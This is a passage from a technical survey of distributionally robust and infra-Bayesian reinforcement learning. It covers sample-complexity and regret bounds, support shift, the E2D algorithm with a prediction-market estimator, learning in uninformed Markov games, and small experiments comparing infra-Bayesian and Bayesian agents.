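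If ρ is smaller than both p_min and (1 − γ)², this factor is a constant and robustness requires almost no extra samples. With γ = 0.9 and p_min = 0.05, the factor is about 2 at ρ = 0.005 and about 36 at ρ = 0.5. Their lower bound at ρ = 0.5 is about 8 times the ordinary rate, again ignoring constants and logarithms, so KL robustness does require more samples at moderate radii, though exactly how many more is still open.

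Once ρ reaches log(1/p_min), which is 3.0 in this example, nature can put all the probability on the worst next state that the nominal model allows. The learner then only needs to learn which next states are possible, not how likely they are. About SA/p_min samples are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of ε.

### Exploring the nominal environment

A generative model lets the learner sample any state directly. Many simulators, and all physical training environments, only let it start an episode and see where its actions lead. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, study this case. The learner plays K episodes of H steps in the nominal environment, and its cumulative robust regret is

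Σ_k [ V* − min over ν of V(π_k, ν) ]

where π_k is its policy in episode k and ν ranges over nature's policies. Regret against the robust value, as used for OLRM, depends on the reward that the learner actually collects. Cumulative robust regret instead depends on what each policy would earn in the worst case, which the learner never observes. It is always at least as large, and a learner that keeps it sublinear has also solved the simulator problem: a policy picked at random from its K episodes is close to robustly optimal on average.

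With total-variation sets, this can be impossible. Suppose that the nominal environment never leads to some state z, but nature can send the learner there with probability 0.1. In z, one of two actions earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. Even with the right action, z is worse than every other state, so nature will send the learner there. Choosing the wrong action lowers the guaranteed reward by 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9, because nature can also make the right action fail with probability 0.1). No training episode ever reaches z, so the learner can only guess which action is right. However it guesses, its regret averages at least 0.045 per episode in one of the two possible cases, so total regret grows linearly with K. A generative model would remove the problem, since the learner could sample from z directly.

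This is known as support shift, and Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting lack of data an information deficit. Earlier papers avoided the deficit by assuming, for example, a fail state, which is a known state where the learner's actions have no effect. If the worst-case transition always leads to that state, the learner has nothing to learn there.

Chi-square and KL sets rule out support shift by definition, because both distances are infinite if nature uses a transition with nominal probability zero. Rare states still matter, but the loss they cause is limited. Over a million episodes, the learner may well miss a state that it has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching in each episode. With a radius of 0.1, nature can make the learner reach that state in about 0.03% of episodes under chi-square, so a learner that doesn't know about the state loses at most about 300H in total. In general,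 this loss grows as √K, where K is the number of episodes. Under KL, the loss can be about 12,000H, and it grows almost in proportion to K until the learner has played enough episodes to see the state.

Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm relies on optimistic estimates of the robust values, as OLRM does. For rectangular chi-square sets, and with no assumption about fail states or about how well the data cover the environment, it finds an ε-optimal robust policy within

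Õ( H⁵(1+ρ)SA / ε² )

steps, which matches their lower bound up to logarithms. With H = 10, S = 10, A = 2, ρ = 1 and ε = 1, this comes to 4 million steps, or 400,000 episodes, before constants and logarithms. Their bound for KL sets has an additional factor of e^{2H²}/p_min, where p_min now covers only transitions that occur under the optimal robust policy. At H = 10 the exponential part is about 10⁸⁷. Their lower bound for KL sets has no such exponential factor, so a much better algorithm or proof may exist.

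## Regret bounds in infra-Bayesian theory and in games with a hidden opponent

The simulator results depend on an accurate nominal model. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, is a theory for learners that have no such model. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Kosoy described it as a framework for handling non-realizability in reinforcement learning, meaning that none of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true.

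*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) argues that this is normal for an agent in the physical world, because an exact Markov description of the world would need astronomically many states. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a further difficulty that arises when two players each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may itself lie outside it, in which case at least one player faces an opponent that their hypotheses don't include.

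A policy can have low regret on every hypothesis and still do badly in an environment that none of the hypotheses describes. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with a good action and a bad one, whose losses don't depend on what the learner observes. The learner's hypotheses are all bandits, in which observations are independent from round to round. Its policy is to take the bad action while the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and to switch permanently to the good action when the pattern breaks. In any bandit the pattern breaks after about two rounds on average, so the policy has low regret on every hypothesis. But if the observations always alternate, the policy takes the bad action forever.

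An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the environment unspecified. It assigns each action a closed, convex set of distributions over observations, called a credal set, and it is true if nature always picks a distribution from that set, by any rule. In the example, the hypothesis that the observations could be anything is true. A learner with low regret on this hypothesis must almost always take the good action.

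A robust MDP, which infra-Bayesian writers also call a supra-MDP, is a hypothesis of this kind. One can be built by merging states of an MDP that is too large to learn. Suppose two states lead to a goal with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9. The merged state then has an uncertainty set containing every probability from 0.6 to 0.9. Nature's choice from this set depends on which of the two states the process is in, and therefore on the history. A policy earns at least as much reward in the large MDP as it guarantees in the small model.

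### Regret against a set-valued model

Let V*(M) be the robust value of a model M. Appel and Kosoy define a learner's regret on M over K episodes as

max over θ consistent with M of [ K · V*(M) − expected total reward under θ ].

Here θ is a complete rule for nature's behaviour, which may depend on the full history. The rule is consistent with M if it always picks from M's sets. The learner knows a class of models but not which are true, and it should have low regret on every model in the class.

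The setting of Lim, Xu and Mannor is a special case of Appel and Kosoy's framework, and Appel and Kosoy call it a very narrow one. In each of Lim, Xu and Mannor's models, the set at a state-action pair is either a single unknown distribution or the known set U(s,a), and their benchmark is the robust value of the true model. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, the learner need not know any of the sets.

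The definition also rewards a learner for exploiting a benign environment, because several models can be true at once. In the earlier example, a safe action is worth 7.5 and a risky one is worth 8 under the nominal model but 7 in the worst case. Suppose the learner's class contains one model with the full uncertainty set for the risky action and another with only the nominal distribution. The first has a robust value of 7.5 and the second has a robust value of 8. If nature always uses the nominal distribution, both models are true, so a learner with low regret on both must earn about 8 per round. The learner can still miss a benign pattern that no model in its class describes.

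The definition does not account for irreversible mistakes, or traps. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates them with two environments. In one, the first action leads to Heaven and the second to Hell, and in the other it is the reverse. The learner stays forever in whichever it enters, so no policy has low regret in both environments. According to the article, neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what to do about traps. Under Appel and Kosoy's definition, a learner that ends up in Hell has no regret. Every action there gives zero reward, so a true model must allow a reward of zero for every action, and its robust value is zero.

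### From estimates to decisions

Appel and Kosoy treat each episode as one decision, where the action is the policy and the observation is the resulting sequence of states and rewards. Their bounds extend the decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary reinforcement learning. The coefficient measures how much reward a learner can lose under models that its data can't yet rule out.

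The first step is to decide when a model fits an estimate. Appel and Kosoy define the distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ as

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν),

where D(μ, ν) is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. The distance is zero if Ψ lies inside Φ. Suppose the estimate is that a coin lands heads with probability 0.5, and the model allows anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The distance from the estimate to the model is zero, since nature could be producing the estimated behaviour under that model. The distance in the other direction is about 0.15.

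The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient is then

min over p of max over μ of E[ V*(M) − f(a) ], subject to E[ D²(M̂(a) → M(a)) ] ≤ ε².

Here M̂ is the current estimate, f(a) is the reward it predicts for action a, and the learner draws a from p. The models M have weights μ that sum to at most 1. The maximum therefore comes from models that have a high robust value and still fit the estimate on the actions the learner takes. The coefficient is "fuzzy" because a model that fits less well can still count with a reduced weight. Appel and Kosoy needed this change because a sharp cutoff gave no guarantee for models beyond it.

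For example, suppose two arms pay 0 or 1, with estimated payment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. The class contains two models, and both allow any probability of at least 0.5 for the first arm. For the second arm, the first model requires at least 0.4 and the second model at least 0.6. If the learner tries the second arm a fraction q of the time, it loses 0.1q relative to the first model. The second model disagrees with the estimate only on the second arm, where the squared distance is about 0.02. Its weight can therefore be at most ε²/(0.02q), and each unit of weight adds 0.1 to the loss. The sum of the two losses is smallest at q ≈ 7ε. For ε = 0.01, the learner should try the second arm about 7% of the time, and the coefficient is about 0.014.

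The algorithm, Estimations to Decisions (E2D), repeats this calculation before every episode. It gets a new estimate, discards models whose total squared distance from past estimates exceeds a bound β, and draws its action from the distribution p that attains the minimum for ε² = β/K. Its regret is at most

2K · dec(√(β/K)) + α + 2Kδ,

where dec is the largest value of the coefficient over all estimates, and δ is the estimator's failure probability. If dec is proportional to ε, the first term grows as √(βK).

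The term α bounds how much the estimator overpredicts reward in total. In ordinary learning, accurate estimates would imply such a bound, but here they don't. If the true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm, nature always chooses a reward of 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9, then the estimates fit the model perfectly but are 0.1 too high every time.

Appel and Kosoy control both errors with an estimator that works like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor, who bets against the current estimate when it falls outside the model's set. If the model is true, these bets are profitable on average. A pessimistic bettor always bets that the reward will be lower than predicted. The estimator chooses its predicted probabilities so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can win more than this total, so neither kind of error can continue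 for long. For N models, β is ln(2N/δ), which doesn't depend on the number of episodes and is 17.5 for a million models and δ = 0.05. The total overprediction is then at most about 4.1√K.

Together with a lower bound, this determines which classes allow a power-law rate, that is, regret of order K^q for some q < 1. If the estimation errors are sublinear, a power-law rate is possible when the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε. It is impossible when the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every such power. The bounds do not determine the best exponent. For example, if the coefficient shrinks as √ε and the contribution of the estimation errors is negligible, the upper bound is K^(3/4) and the lower bound is K^(1/2).

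### Rates for episodic robust MDPs

Before this work, the best bound for episodic robust MDPs came from V-ol, the algorithm Tian and colleagues used to achieve the K^(2/3) rate for Markov games with hidden actions. A robust MDP becomes such a game if each of the opponent's actions specifies how nature will respond to every action the learner might take.

V-ol can't keep the usual table of values for combinations of actions, because it doesn't see the opponent's. It stores one optimistic value V for each step and state, and runs a separate bandit algorithm there to choose actions. After each visit, it moves V towards the reward plus the value of the next state plus a bonus. On the t-th visit the step size is (GH + 1)/(GH + t), so a larger G gives more weight to recent experience. The regret is of order √(GH⁵SAK) + KH/G, up to logarithms and a smaller term. With G = 1, as in an earlier algorithm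 for self-play, the bound is linear in K. The best choice of G gives

Õ( H² S^(1/3) A^(1/3) K^(2/3) )

once K is at least H³SA. The bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has, and the algorithm is computationally efficient.

Appel and Kosoy's regret bound is Õ(H√(S³AK)). The class of all robust MDPs is too large for their market, so they use a class of simpler models. At each step and state, a simpler model recommends one action and sets a lower bound involving the expected reward and a function of the next state. It does not restrict what follows any other action. By the robust Bellman equation, these lower bounds are enough to guarantee the robust value. The coefficient for robust MDPs is at most of order √(HSA) · ε, and β is of order HS², which together give the regret bound.

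The two bounds use different reward scales. Tian and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, and so up to H per episode. Appel and Kosoy assume that the robust MDP is 1-bounded, which means that nature has at least one way to behave that keeps the expected remaining reward at or below 1, whatever the policy and at every point in the episode. Dividing the rewards by H ensures this, so on Tian and colleagues' scale, Appel and Kosoy's bound is H²√(S³AK). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is smaller than Tian and colleagues' bound only if K > S⁷A, which means more than 20 million episodes for S = 10 and A = 2. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

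### Opponents who move at the same time

Appel and Kosoy describe Tian and colleagues' setting as a special case of their own, but *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* points out that Appel and Kosoy's √K bound for robust MDPs doesn't apply to Markov games in general. In a robust MDP, nature responds to the learner's action. In a Markov game, both players move at once, so the learner can benefit from being unpredictable. For example, if each player chooses heads or tails and the learner earns 1 when the choices match, the learner can guarantee 1/2 on average by tossing a coin. If nature responds to the learner's choice, the learner can guarantee nothing. A learner that earns nothing therefore has no regret by Appel and Kosoy's benchmark, but its regret against the value of the Markov game is K/2.

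The same paper's intermediate regret measure, introduced in February 2026, uses the empirical Nash value as its benchmark. This is the value of a game in which the opponent may use, in each state, only the policies it played there during the K episodes. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent plays rock for the first half of the games and paper for the second. If the opponent is limited to these two moves, the learner's best strategy is to play paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third, which guarantees an expected payoff of 1/3 per game. The benchmark is therefore K/3, compared with 0 for the robust value and K/2 for the best fixed policy in hindsight.

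The paper gives an algorithm, based on V-learning, whose regret against this benchmark is

Õ( min{ √K + (CK)^(1/3), √(LK) } ),

omitting factors of H, S and A. L is one more than the number of times the opponent changes its policy. C adds up how far the opponent's play is from the fixed mixture of its own policies that would hurt the learner most. In the rock-paper-scissors example C is K/2, so the first bound is of order K^(2/3), but L is only 2, so the second gives √K. The algorithm doesn't need to know C or L. If both are of order K, the rate is still K^(2/3).

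In November, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) achieved √K regret in the worst case in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*. They first show that V-learning has trouble doing so because its estimates lag behind the opponent. Suppose a state causes no loss in the first 990,000 of a million episodes and a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. The running average never exceeds 0.01, so the part of the algorithm that decides whether to go there receives a total loss of at most 100 instead of 10,000. Forgetting old data faster reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier. Liu and colleagues prove that the V-learning method underlying the February algorithm can't do better than K^(2/3) regret in the worst case, whatever fixed setting it uses.

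Their own algorithm keeps a long list of candidate tables, each with a predicted loss for every state, and learns a separate policy for each. After an episode, it checks each candidate's prediction at the visited states against the observed loss plus the same candidate's prediction for the next state. Candidates that predicted too little lose weight. In each state the learner mixes the candidates' policies, using local weights that limit the mismatch between predictions at successive steps whatever the opponent does. The regret against the empirical Nash value is

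Õ( H^(3/2) S √(AK) ).

The dependence on K and A is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 materially influenced the algorithm and its analysis.

Here S counts the states across all steps, whereas Tian et al. and Appel and Kosoy count the states at one step. If S instead counts the states at one step, the November bound becomes H^(5/2) S √(AK). This is smaller than V-ol's bound when K exceeds H³S⁴A, which is again 20 million episodes for H = S = 10 and A = 2.

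| Algorithm | Regret, with S states per step and rewards up to 1 per step | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|
| V-ol (Tian and colleagues) | H² S^(1/3) A^(1/3) K^(2/3) | Yes |
| E2D (Appel and Kosoy) | H² S^(3/2) √(AK) | No |
| Liu and colleagues, November 2026 | H^(5/2) S √(AK) | No |

The November result doesn't imply Appel and Kosoy's either. If one again treats nature's plans as the opponent's actions, it covers robust MDPs only when nature commits to a memoryless policy before each episode. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, nature can react to everything that has happened during the episode.

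### The open problem of efficiency

Nobody has yet found a polynomial-time algorithm with √K regret for either setting. Appel and Kosoy ask whether one exists for robust MDPs, and Liu and colleagues ask the same for Markov games. The list in the November algorithm can contain up to (HK + 1)^S tables, where S is again the total number of states. With ten steps, ten states per step and a million episodes, that is about 10^700 tables. Appel and Kosoy note that a polynomial-time algorithm with √K regret exists if the learner can see the opponent's actions.

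Kosoy and Pathak study the simpler problem of robust bandits, which have no states, and give the first polynomial-time algorithm with √K regret over K rounds for one family of them. In this family, the arms are points in one ball and the outcomes are points in another, the reward is linear, and unknown linear equations relate the chosen arm to the average outcome. The adversary can produce any outcomes that satisfy the equations on average. The learner doesn't have to discover the equations completely, because it can ignore possibilities that the adversary never uses. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so an efficient method for robust MDPs would have to exploit special structure of its own.

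### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it calls the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The agent keeps a finite set of hypotheses, updates them on what it observes, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value. It handles only problems without states and doesn't use E2D.

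In the first test of robustness, the first arm pays with probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities can change at every step. The agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees a probability of at least 0.4 instead of 0.3. It does better in the worst case than Bayesian agents that are certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, but Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. The agent learns nothing in this test and would keep choosing the second arm even if the first repeatedly paid more.

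The second test is Newcomb's problem, in which the environment depends on the agent's policy. The agent can take a closed box, or the closed box and another that contains $1. The closed box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, and the agent chose the better option at every accuracy tested. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so here too it had nothing to learn.

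The third test does involve learning, because the agent doesn't know which of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent uses no such probability and prepares for the worse case. The table leaves out a second type of Bayesian agent, which explores at random and gave broadly similar results.

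| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matches a Bayesian agent with the right prior in risky worlds and does far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is 39.6, about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. Each choice of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so the median corresponds to 99 such choices and the 95th percentile, 40, to 100.

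Aryal and colleagues say that their agents' regret still grows linearly. The experiments therefore test the worst-case decision rule on small problems, but not the sublinear regret bounds or learning in robust MDPs with states.
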